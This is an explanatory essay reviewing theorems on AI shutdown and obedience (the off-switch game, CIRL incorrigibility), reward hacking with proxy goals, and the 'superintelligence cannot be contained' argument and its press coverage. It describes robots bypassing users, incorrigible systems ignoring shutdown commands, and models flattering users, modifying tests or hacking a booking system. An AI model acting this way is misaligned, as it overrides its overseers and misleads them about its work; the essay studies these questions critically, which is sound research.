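A bell curve and a neat pattern of mistakes are typically unrealistic, according to Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They allowed any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers. These are the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the user judges correctly in each of the two cases. A robot should act without asking, if its plan is worth anything on average, when the benefit it expects to lose from wrongly blocked good plans exceeds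 the harm it expects to avoid from rightly blocked bad ones. (The inequality printed in their paper lacks a term and could never hold, but this version follows from the expected values in their proof.)

Their result means a robot may bypass a user who is merely cautious. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of its plan, and the user stops every bad plan but also turns down one good plan in eight. Deferring is worth 1.8 × 7/8 = 1.575 and acting is worth 1.6, so the robot does better by not asking, even though many people would call that user a careful supervisor.

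*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a user who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot learns the user's preferences from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the user is perfectly rational. A user who is not perfectly rational is better off with a robot that sometimes disobeys. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one available.

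They didn't regard this as a disaster. A car should hand over control if its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A robot with an accurate picture of its user improves matters by disobeying, but one that is equally confident and wrong about its user is dangerous.

### A robot with the wrong model

Milli and colleagues tested this by leaving some things the user cared about out of the robot's model. The robot disobeyed more than it should have, and in some cases the user would have been better off with a machine that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, which is a safer mistake. The researchers suggested a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether the orders fit its model. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying.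 The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave an example in which the robot's uncertainty doesn't help at all. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, there is a one in ten chance that the programmers got a plus or minus sign wrong in the robot's reward function. The robot is also unsure about one fact about the user's preferences. In half of all cases, that fact makes a certain action a loss of 50 for the user, but a robot with the faulty sign counts it as a gain of 54. That robot also counts the action as a gain in the other half, so no order from the user can change its decision.

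The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the user can gain from the other 95%. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the command, the user can secure an average of 0.9, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the command works.

Carey accepts that the original theorem would apply if the programmers had made no errors. But people want an off switch for when something else has gone wrong, and giving the robot flawless beliefs is harder than building one small, reliable shutdown mechanism. Carey therefore calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

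The error can come from a standard method of inferring goals rather than a bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks, where only the person knows which shape is wanted. The robot's inference method treats the person's moves as those of someone working alone. At one point, placing a block at the side is right for either shape, while placing one on top is right only for the shape the person doesn't want. The person's best signal is therefore a block at the side, but it is weak evidence. If the robot starts out 30% confident in the correct shape, this move raises its confidence to only 46%, and it builds the wrong one. The person can do nothing to stop it, despite being perfectly rational and the robot being unsure of the goal.

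Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to be understood. They prove that one move is then enough in a class of games where different goals can be matched with different actions. So the framework can achieve more than it does with the standard robot, but the guarantee again depends on the robot having the right model of the person.

### A robot that knows more than its user

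In the original game, the user knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, call this "a major limitation", because the shutdown problem is most worrying for machines that know much more than people.

They illustrate the problem with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be written for the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. The values of running it are as follows:

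| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So the best assistant for a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without asking.

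If the assistant could tell the user everything it knew, it could always defer without losing anything. But Garber and colleagues found examples where giving the user somewhat more information, or letting the assistant send a slightly more detailed message, makes the assistant defer less often.

In the file example, the user has no reason to complain, because the assistant bypasses the user only when this raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that a model's payoff may omit things people care about, and that bypassing people is more worrying when it does. They leave open how often cases like theirs occur in practice.

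### "Provably beneficial"

Russell was using the phrase "provably beneficial" before most of this work appeared. In his slides for a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he credits joint work with his co-authors on the off-switch paper and others. In another set, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, he states that his Berkeley centre aims to turn AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". By 2019, in slides also posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), this research goal had become a claim: "Provably beneficial AI is possible and desirable". Russell acknowledged in the slides that people are difficult to model, and in the earlier set he calls them "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed".

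Russell gave the fullest popular account in *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" and explains the solution with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the hotel's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user will say yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Russell adds that the robot should be less willing to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

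Russell also warns that if your axioms aren't true of the real world, "you've proved something about an imaginary world". An engineer can treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid, but only after checking that the forces on it are too small to bend it much. Cryptographers have proved that codes are secure, but attackers then exploited information leaks that the proofs didn't cover.

He then sketches a theorem he would like to have, which would describe a machine's components and conclude that, with very high probability, its behaviour would be almost as good for people as that of any machine with the same capabilities. The conclusion would have to hold however clever the components became. He adds that researchers are still "a long way" from proving such a theorem about highly intelligent machines outside a model.

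In the book, "provably beneficial" describes a theorem that nobody has proved, and the off-switch result is a step towards it. The phrase is easily misread as the name of an existing kind of machine. It also describes more than an off switch can provide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that being open to human correction and being good for people overall are logically independent. For example, a robot that always waits for approval will still do harm if its user approves bad plans.

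Russell's shorter pieces leave less room for the conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls uncertainty "crucial" to making AI provably beneficial, however intelligent the AI may be. The word means only that such systems need uncertainty, but a quick reader could easily conclude that uncertainty is enough and that people can already build them. His essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences makes the more modest claim that uncertainty leads to behaviour that is "more robust, controllable, and deferential". The off-switch game supports this claim, at least in the model.

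The philosopher Sven Neth takes the word "provably" literally. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), he reuses the hotel example but supposes that the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90. Booking without asking now has an expected value of 40, and asking a user who never gives a misleading answer has an expected value of 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, the assistant should book without asking. Misleading answers could easily be that common, since the assistant might mishear the user, or the user might lie, even to themselves.

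Neth accepts that the assistant would still want to hear the answer, but an assistant that listens and then books the hotel anyway hasn't deferred. His most damaging point is that the game may not achieve its purpose, which was to spare designers the nearly impossible job of writing down exactly what people want. If answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about people's preferences, and these may be just as hard to get right.

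Neth also questions the theorem's assumptions that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation, and a robot that expects to make mistakes in updating, or that gives extra weight to the worst case, can have reason to refuse even free information. Neth concludes that researchers must choose between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines, and weak assumptions, which apply widely but guarantee little. These objections count against the word "provably", but they don't show that real machines would rarely defer, and Neth doesn't dispute the broader idea of teaching machines our preferences as we go along.

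The other well-known popular account is Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). Christian had praised Russell in a blurb for *Human Compatible*, saying that no researcher "has shown more clearly a pathway forward". He discusses the off-switch game in a chapter on uncertainty. The same chapter covers one of the result's main weaknesses, through work by Milli and colleagues on robots whose models of people are wrong.

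### What readers took away

Some readers of *Human Compatible* weren't much concerned with the theorem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as "a crystallized proof" that leading scientists had come to take AI safety seriously. That proof rests on Russell's standing as a scientist, so it doesn't depend on the theorem's assumption that users are rational.

Another reader, in *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, concluded that people must control AI and that they can, "according to Russell, with good engineering". This fairly reports Russell's optimism but leaves out how far he thinks we are from a proof. By contrast, a reader on an alignment forum, who had been confused about what "provably beneficial" meant in the mission of Russell's centre, was glad to find the pages on mathematical guarantees.

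Some researchers who cite the paper are more careful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states the result with both main conditions: the robot's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, and the person's interventions must be rational enough to be informative. It then explicitly conjectures that AI systems will by default have settled goals instead of uncertain ones. If that is right, the theorem is true but doesn't cover the usual case.

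These examples are milder than the over-readings of the coherence theorems, where writers credited the mathematics with a conclusion it doesn't contain. Here the conclusion is usually about right, but people leave out its conditions, mainly when they shorten the argument to a slide or a sentence.

### What the authors say now

In a 2024 paper with Garber and colleagues, Russell still calls the original game "a guide toward" solving the shutdown problem, but he and his co-authors show that the game's conclusion can fail if the machine has private information.

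Anca Dragan, another of the original authors, went on to work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she describes how researchers moved from writing down a machine's goals to having the machine learn them from people and stay uncertain about them. She then asks, "So we're good now, right?" and answers that the problem is not solved.

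She still thinks uncertainty helps. For example, a system that has seen people reward a little persuasion shouldn't conclude that they would like a lot of it. But uncertainty "doesn't handle suboptimality", because a system that learns from systematically biased feedback will still draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose you ask an AI to book a table at a full restaurant, and it hacks the booking system to replace someone else's name with yours. If all you see is your reservation, you will give it a thumbs up.

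Dragan's main worry has also changed. Around 2015 she feared that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't recognise that it should leave a house of cards standing. Today's language models have learned that people care about such things, but she says researchers don't know how to extract that knowledge and make it the system's goal. The off-switch game doesn't address this problem, because its robot has the right goal from the start.

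## Do theorems about imperfect goals show that any mistake ends in disaster?

Designers can rarely give a machine exactly the right goal, so they settle for a proxy reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what can go wrong when a machine maximises a proxy that leaves out some of the things people value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when increasing a proxy reward can lower the true reward. Neither paper proves that an imperfect goal leads to disaster, though people sometimes summarise the results that way.

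### A goal that leaves something out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a robot that keeps raising one attribute must eventually lower another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the robot pushes the proxy as high as resources allow. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little more to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

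That isn't always bad for the person. The main theorem guarantees a bad result under two conditions:

- **Compactness:** for any level of utility, the states that are both affordable and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- **A low floor:** at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough to do the damage.

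If compactness holds, for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot will end up at or below that level. Without compactness, a robot could fully maximise some incomplete proxy without this happening.

Suppose two goods, a and b, share a budget of 2, and the proxy counts only a. The person starts with 1 of each, and the robot moves the budget from b to a. The table shows how the person's utility changes if it is the sum of the goods' natural logarithms, and if it is the sum of their square roots.

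| a | b | ln a + ln b | √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 | 1.69 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.92 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0 | falls without limit | 1.41 |

Logarithms suit goods like food and water, where having none of one is fatal however much you have of the other. Square roots suit goods like two streaming services. Since neither good can be negative, both versions satisfy compactness. The square-root version fails the low-floor condition, because b can't go below 0 and having none of it still leaves a utility of 1.41. In the logarithmic version, a floor of 0 is low enough for any loss you name. (Strictly, the theorem needs a utility that is finite everywhere, and ln 0 isn't. Measuring each good by its logarithm fixes this.)

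With square-root utility, the incomplete proxy can even help. A person who starts with 0.25 of each good and the rest of the budget unspent has a utility of 1, which the robot raises to 1.41. Utility also need not fall when compactness fails. If the person's utility is a + b, and b can go into debt without limit, utility stays at 2 however far into debt the robot pushes b.

The theorem also doesn't imply that loss can be unlimited in a world with a fixed floor. If a law kept b at 0.01 or above, even the logarithmic utility couldn't fall below −3.92. The paper's recommendation example has such a limit. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A robot that maximises only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, gets about 7.1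 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A caption describes this example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but with these numbers the loss can't be unlimited.

The loss also depends on the proxy staying fixed and the robot being free to change the attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds those attributes constant, any increase in a suitable proxy also benefits the person. If the person can also keep changing which attributes the proxy covers, the process converges on the best possible outcome. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large and unknown set of things.

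*Consequences of Misaligned AI* mentions no conditions in its title. Its abstract refers to "necessary and sufficient conditions" without stating them, and modestly describes the result as "a theoretical scenario" in which interaction with the robot is desirable. But the caption of the first figure says the paper proves that giving a robot one permanent proxy "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility". A reader who stops there won't know about the square-root case.

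### A change that pleases only the proxy

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because omitting one room is never enough to reverse a ranking.

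The owner's goal and the second proxy become a hackable pair if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 by the proxy. Tossing a coin, then cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, is worth 1/2 on average by both. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the value by the proxy but lowers it for the owner.

The same thing happens in any finite MDP. A policy's value is the sum of its actions' rewards, each weighted by how often the agent takes that action, with later actions discounted. An agent that can randomise can adjust these frequencies as finely as it likes. We can picture each reward function as a tilted plane above the space of possible frequencies. Unless one plane is level or both tilt in exactly the same direction, some small step goes up one plane and down the other. So over all stochastic policies (those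 that may use chance), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, because that still leaves room for a small step in any direction.

Skalse and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never use chance. Whatever the true reward is, there is a proxy that never reverses its rankings and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their theorem requires only that two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this small error. The condition is too weak because if a robot has just two policies, a proxy that isn't indifferent between them must either agree with the true reward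 or reverse it. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action, not all lie on a single line. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe proxy will be useful or easy to find.

A hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to disaster. A robot that fully maximises the second proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, so the owner gets at least two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One problem is that the definition treats behaviour that scores low on the proxy but high on the true goal the same as the more worrying reverse. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, which makes the proxy and the true goal a hackable pair, but a robot optimising that proxy is unlikely to solve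 climate change.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use a less strict definition of hackability. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if maximising it leaves people worse off than that policy would. If the reference robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, it cleans 1.5 rooms on average, so the second proxy is not hackable by this definition.

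The 2022 paper's title is accurate, but its abstract omits an exception. It states that when policies can involve chance, two reward functions are safe from hacking only if one is constant. Equivalent pairs, such as a reward function and its double, are also safe. The discussion goes further than the theorem, concluding that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". It is reasonable to call them hackable, but it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized, as the cleaning robot example shows. Skalse and colleagues also credit Turner and colleagues with proving that optimal policies tend to seek power "in most MDPs", but that proof covers only MDPs with certain symmetries.

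### How later papers cite the two results

Four of the five sentences examined here that cite the 2020 paper are fair. Skalse and colleagues say its loss arises "under suitable assumptions". They understate its scope by requiring both decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, when the paper suggests that either could be enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) mention in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that the 2020 result has conditions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites the 2020 paper once for scenarios that may turn out to be easily avoidable, and again in a list of work on limiting how hard a system optimises. The second citation is loose but defensible, because one of the 2020 paper's remedies requires the robot to change the world slowly.

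The fifth comes from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings. It credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with proving "under mild conditions that reward hacking should be expected by default". This over-reads the theorem. One of the theorem's conditions is that running out of one thing can cancel any gain in the others, which isn't mild, and no theorem about a fixed proxy pushed to its limit shows what happens by default in practice.

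The same sentence in the survey credits Skalse and colleagues with showing that unhackable proxies are "very rare in complex environments", but their results are about whether such proxies exist, not how rare they are. Over all stochastic policies, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward, even in simple environments. For the finite sets of policies their theorem covers, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that is neither.

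Seven other papers also cite the 2022 result, and three of them get it wrong. Two leave out the set of policies. Cross and colleagues report that "essentially no unhackable pairs" exist, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the abstract's claim about constant rewards, adding that any non-trivial proxy has exploits. The 2026 paper then applies this claim to prompts, treating a user's request as the proxy and the user's intention as the true reward. That step needs a further premise linking prompts to reward functions, because a prompt is not a reward function in an MDP.

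The third, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), says Skalse and colleagues formalise the case where optimising a proxy "strictly decreases" the true reward. Their abstract introduces reward hacking in roughly that way, but their formal definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exist. The other four papers describe the work accurately. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates both theorems, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that the definition is strict. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) credit Skalse and colleagues only with defining or characterising reward hacking.

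These are too few sentences to show how common each mistake is. But two of the mistakes closely follow the wording of the 2022 abstract, so some writers may have relied on the abstract instead of the theorem.

### Newer theorems with broad claims

The abstract of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* claims that its results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information a goal must contain about what its designer wants, if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

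information ≥ D / p

Here, p is the highest chance the agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is how far the designer's safety threshold is above what the agent would achieve with a random goal.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, even one that differs only by a misplaced cup. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent of each other. "Catastrophic" is also a technical term for any result below the safety threshold. That threshold can be set as high as the best result an agent could achieve without knowing its environment or what its designer wants.

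Whether the limit is impractical depends on the numbers. In the paper's simplest case, suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The goal must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. The paper's example of a prohibitive amount is the terabytes it might take to specify one outcome. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. If 1% of outcomes are safe, picking out a safe one takes fewer than seven bits.

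The paper is more careful elsewhere. It proves that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do some good using a proxy that contains very little information. It also acknowledges that AI systems with frozen parameters "are not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective at deployment time", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

Wang and Huang write in their abstract that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They prove that an agent scored on only some aspects of quality will put too little effort into the rest, making the result worse than the best possible. The shortfall can be tiny. Suppose the two goods with square-root utility are now two aspects of quality, and the agent gives the unmeasured one 90% of its proper weight. Its utility is then 1.997 instead of 2. Wang and Huang also claim in the abstract that hacking becomes more severe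 "without bound" as agents get more tools, but they prove that the unmeasured share of quality approaches 100%, its maximum, if spending on evaluation grows too slowly.

Cross and colleagues are clearer about what their theorems show. They respond to Neth's objection that the 2020 model considers only proxies that completely ignore some attributes. A proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to the loss if it gets the trade-offs wrong. For example, a robot that maximises a + 0.01b values both goods but still spends the whole budget on a.

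Cross and colleagues also consider training that guarantees that a machine's values closely match people's in nearly all states of the world. If the states form a continuous range, some catastrophic value function always meets this guarantee. The proof starts with people's real values and adds a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the machine rates that state best. They call this construction "not particularly natural" and point out that their result doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a machine. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. That proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a policy either.

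*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also has a broad title, but it states that its first theorem "applies only to our canonical example", which has three states. An agent passes through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a very good one, and then usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the proxy gives even modest credit for the unpleasant state, the agent may stay there forever, which is the worst possible result in the model. An earlier version of the paper compares this to a trained agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching the key, and notes that such outcomes are not catastrophic.

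### What gaming by current models adds

AI systems do exploit their rewards. Language models flatter users and pad their answers, and coding agents have modified the tests that check their work. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, models learn to look good under evaluation without doing what people wanted, and the failure rarely looks like total collapse. In experiments with simpler systems, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimizing an imperfect proxy past some point often, but not always, lowers the true reward. An earlier study that Skalse and colleagues describe found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

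This evidence supports part of the bridging premise by showing that real training can push a proxy hard enough for its gaps to matter. It doesn't show that the losses have no limit. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the known ways for proxies to fail "do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful".

The lack of a disaster so far doesn't count against the theorems either. Developers revise rewards when they notice a problem and often stop training early, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a fixed proxy optimized to its limit. It would be more informative to measure what a reward leaves out and whether the harm levels off as training continues, as it does with square roots, or keeps growing, as with logarithms.

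## How did press releases and news reports turn formal arguments into predictions?

Most of the people who read too much into the results discussed so far were researchers, or readers who followed research closely. Two other arguments reached a wider public through press offices and news sites. In January 2021, reports spread that nobody would be able to control a superintelligent AI. These reports were about a correct theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues on the limits of computation. In September 2022, reports spread that AI would probably wipe out humanity, this time about an argument from six assumptions that isn't quite a theorem.

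### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine in finite time, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

Suppose a procedure H could correctly determine whether any program halts on a given input. You could then write a program M that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt if it ran on its own text. M loops forever if the result is yes and halts if it is no. When M runs on its own text, it does the opposite of H's result, so H can't be correct for every program.

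Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker could be used to build H, which is impossible. They describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs a computation in isolation and harms people once that computation finishes, so it does harm if and only if the computation halts. A checker that could always tell whether a program will harm people could therefore tell whether any computation halts.

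For example, the computation could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, implies there is no such number. This version of HaltHarm eventually hurts someone if the conjecture is false, and is otherwise harmless. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to classify the program.

The proof doesn't involve intelligence. An ordinary laptop with enough memory could run HaltHarm, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the same limit applies to everyday software. They write that we can't prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day without this happening. They doubt we can count on a superintelligence to be as safe in practice, but add that computability theory "cannot answer this question".

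"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies the theorem to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine's program can imitate any other program, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. These assumptions aren't quite enough to prove the conclusion. It follows if the machine carries out whatever program its input contains, including the harmful operation. It doesn't follow if the machine can run any program but always skips that operation, because we already know the machine won't use it.

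### What a checker can still do

The theorem rules out a checker that covers every program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker that may answer "not sure" can keep every harmful program from running, as long as its operators run only the programs it clears. For instance, it could clear only programs that come with a proof of safety, since checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is hard. The theorem implies that any such checker will fail to clear some harmless programs.

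Alfonseca and colleagues wouldn't count this as containment. They define a containment strategy as one that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so a strategy that stops the machine even once without such a reason doesn't qualify.

Setting a time limit also avoids the halting problem. A checker can find out whether a program will use the harmful operation in its first billion steps by running it in isolation for that many steps. Predicting how people would react to a real machine is much harder, but not because of Turing's theorem.

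In the 2021 version of the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues added a passage about approximate solutions. They wrote that, at best, we would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. Even a tiny error rate could matter if one mistake might kill everyone. But the conclusion that we can never be perfectly sure whether a machine is harmful is much weaker than the conclusion that we can't control it.

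The paper's example of how hard this is in practice is the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify it for every size. When the paper appeared, all attempts to show that about 40 candidates with five internal states never halt had failed. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024, which shows that people can sometimes answer particular cases of an undecidable question even though no method answers them all.

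### From "total containment" to "control"

In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that "such containment is, in principle, impossible". In the 2021 version, they changed "such containment" to the more careful "total containment", but they also changed "infeasible" to "impossible" where the preprint had called strict containment "theoretically (and practically) infeasible". The word "practically" goes beyond the theorem and fits badly with the passage about small error rates. Still, a careful reader of the published abstract would notice "we argue", "total", "in principle" and a sentence that begins "Assuming that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes all the programs".

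The press release dropped all of the paper's qualifications. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where two of the authors worked, sent it to journalists on 11 January 2021. The headline of *Computer Scientists* (2021), as the release is cited here, continued "We Wouldn't Be Able to Control Superintelligent Machines". According to its first paragraph, the research "shows that it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". This replaced the abstract's "argue" with "shows" and "total containment" with "control". Further down, where the abstract had "in principle", the release had "fundamentally impossible", which sounds stronger. The release never mentioned the assumption that the machine can imitate any program.

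The change from "containing" to "controlling" matters because controlling a machine, in the ordinary sense, includes designing it well in the first place. The paper may have encouraged the change, since its function for blocking harmful programs is named Control. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* had almost the same text, but below the headline it made the narrower claim that algorithms cannot contain a harmful AI.

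Near the end, the release nearly stated the theorem but changed its quantifier. The paper concludes that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the containment problem, while the release says that no single algorithm can determine whether "an AI" would harm the world. But we can determine this for some AIs, such as a chess program running on a computer with no connection to anything else.

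The release also quoted co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that you might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped. He fairly described one problem with an unlimited search, but a deadline would solve it. The AI would stay switched off if the checker hadn't cleared it by then.

Both the paper and the release add that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This claim comes from a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. He proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. (The paper states this for any property that some Turing machines, Turing's abstract model of a computer, have and others lack. That is too broad, because some of these properties, such as how many states a machine has, are easy to check.)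 But we could notice that one program was beating human experts at everything without being able to classify every possible program.

IMDEA Networks, the Madrid institute that employed another of the authors, published *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* on 13 January 2021. It reported that the researchers "have shown" that controlling such an AI would not be possible, "with the dangers that that would entail". So two of the authors' own institutions had removed the qualifications, and journalists could copy the resulting text word for word.

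Some journalists were more careful than the releases. TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) said the scientists had used calculations "to argue" their case and quoted the sentence beginning "Assuming" in full. Synced (2021) reported that control "could become fundamentally impossible". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021), a repost of a news report, opened with "may be theoretically impossible".

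ScienceAlert's original headline was "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI", according to Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021). Mind Matters called the article the paper's media release, so its readers would have taken a reporter's summary for the institute's own account. When ScienceAlert reissued the story as Nield (2023), it weakened the headline slightly by changing "Show" to "Suggest". But the new opening said scientists had "crunched the numbers" on how likely we are to control such a machine, and that the answer was "Almost definitely not".

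The press release used the phrase "theoretical calculations" for a proof of two short paragraphs that contains no numerical calculations and gives no probabilities. Another version of the ScienceAlert article suggests that a superintelligence could "hold every possible computer program in its memory at once", which no machine could do because there are infinitely many programs. A universal machine can run any program it is given, which is a different ability, but the abstract's phrase about a program that "includes all the programs" makes the two easy to confuse.

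The coverage had been better in 2016, when Motherboard reported on the preprint. Its article also claimed that a superintelligence would be impossible to contain, but warned that this was "all theory, not a guarantee about the future material state of the world". It pointed out that even if one algorithm can't predict another's behaviour, we might still be able to design an algorithm that behaves properly. Manuel Alfonseca disagreed, telling the reporter he believed it "would not be feasible to make sure" that a superintelligent AI would never harm people. His wording was fair because he stated this as a belief and claimed only that safety couldn't be guaranteed.

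### The reply from Cambridge

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected publicly six weeks after the press release. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) noted that many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. If that were true, they wrote, money spent on AI safety or on formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended) would be wasted.

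The main reply from CSER's researchers was that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers have also proved that a whole operating system meets its specification. The researchers argued that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and that most programmers hardly ever need to worry about whether their code will halt.

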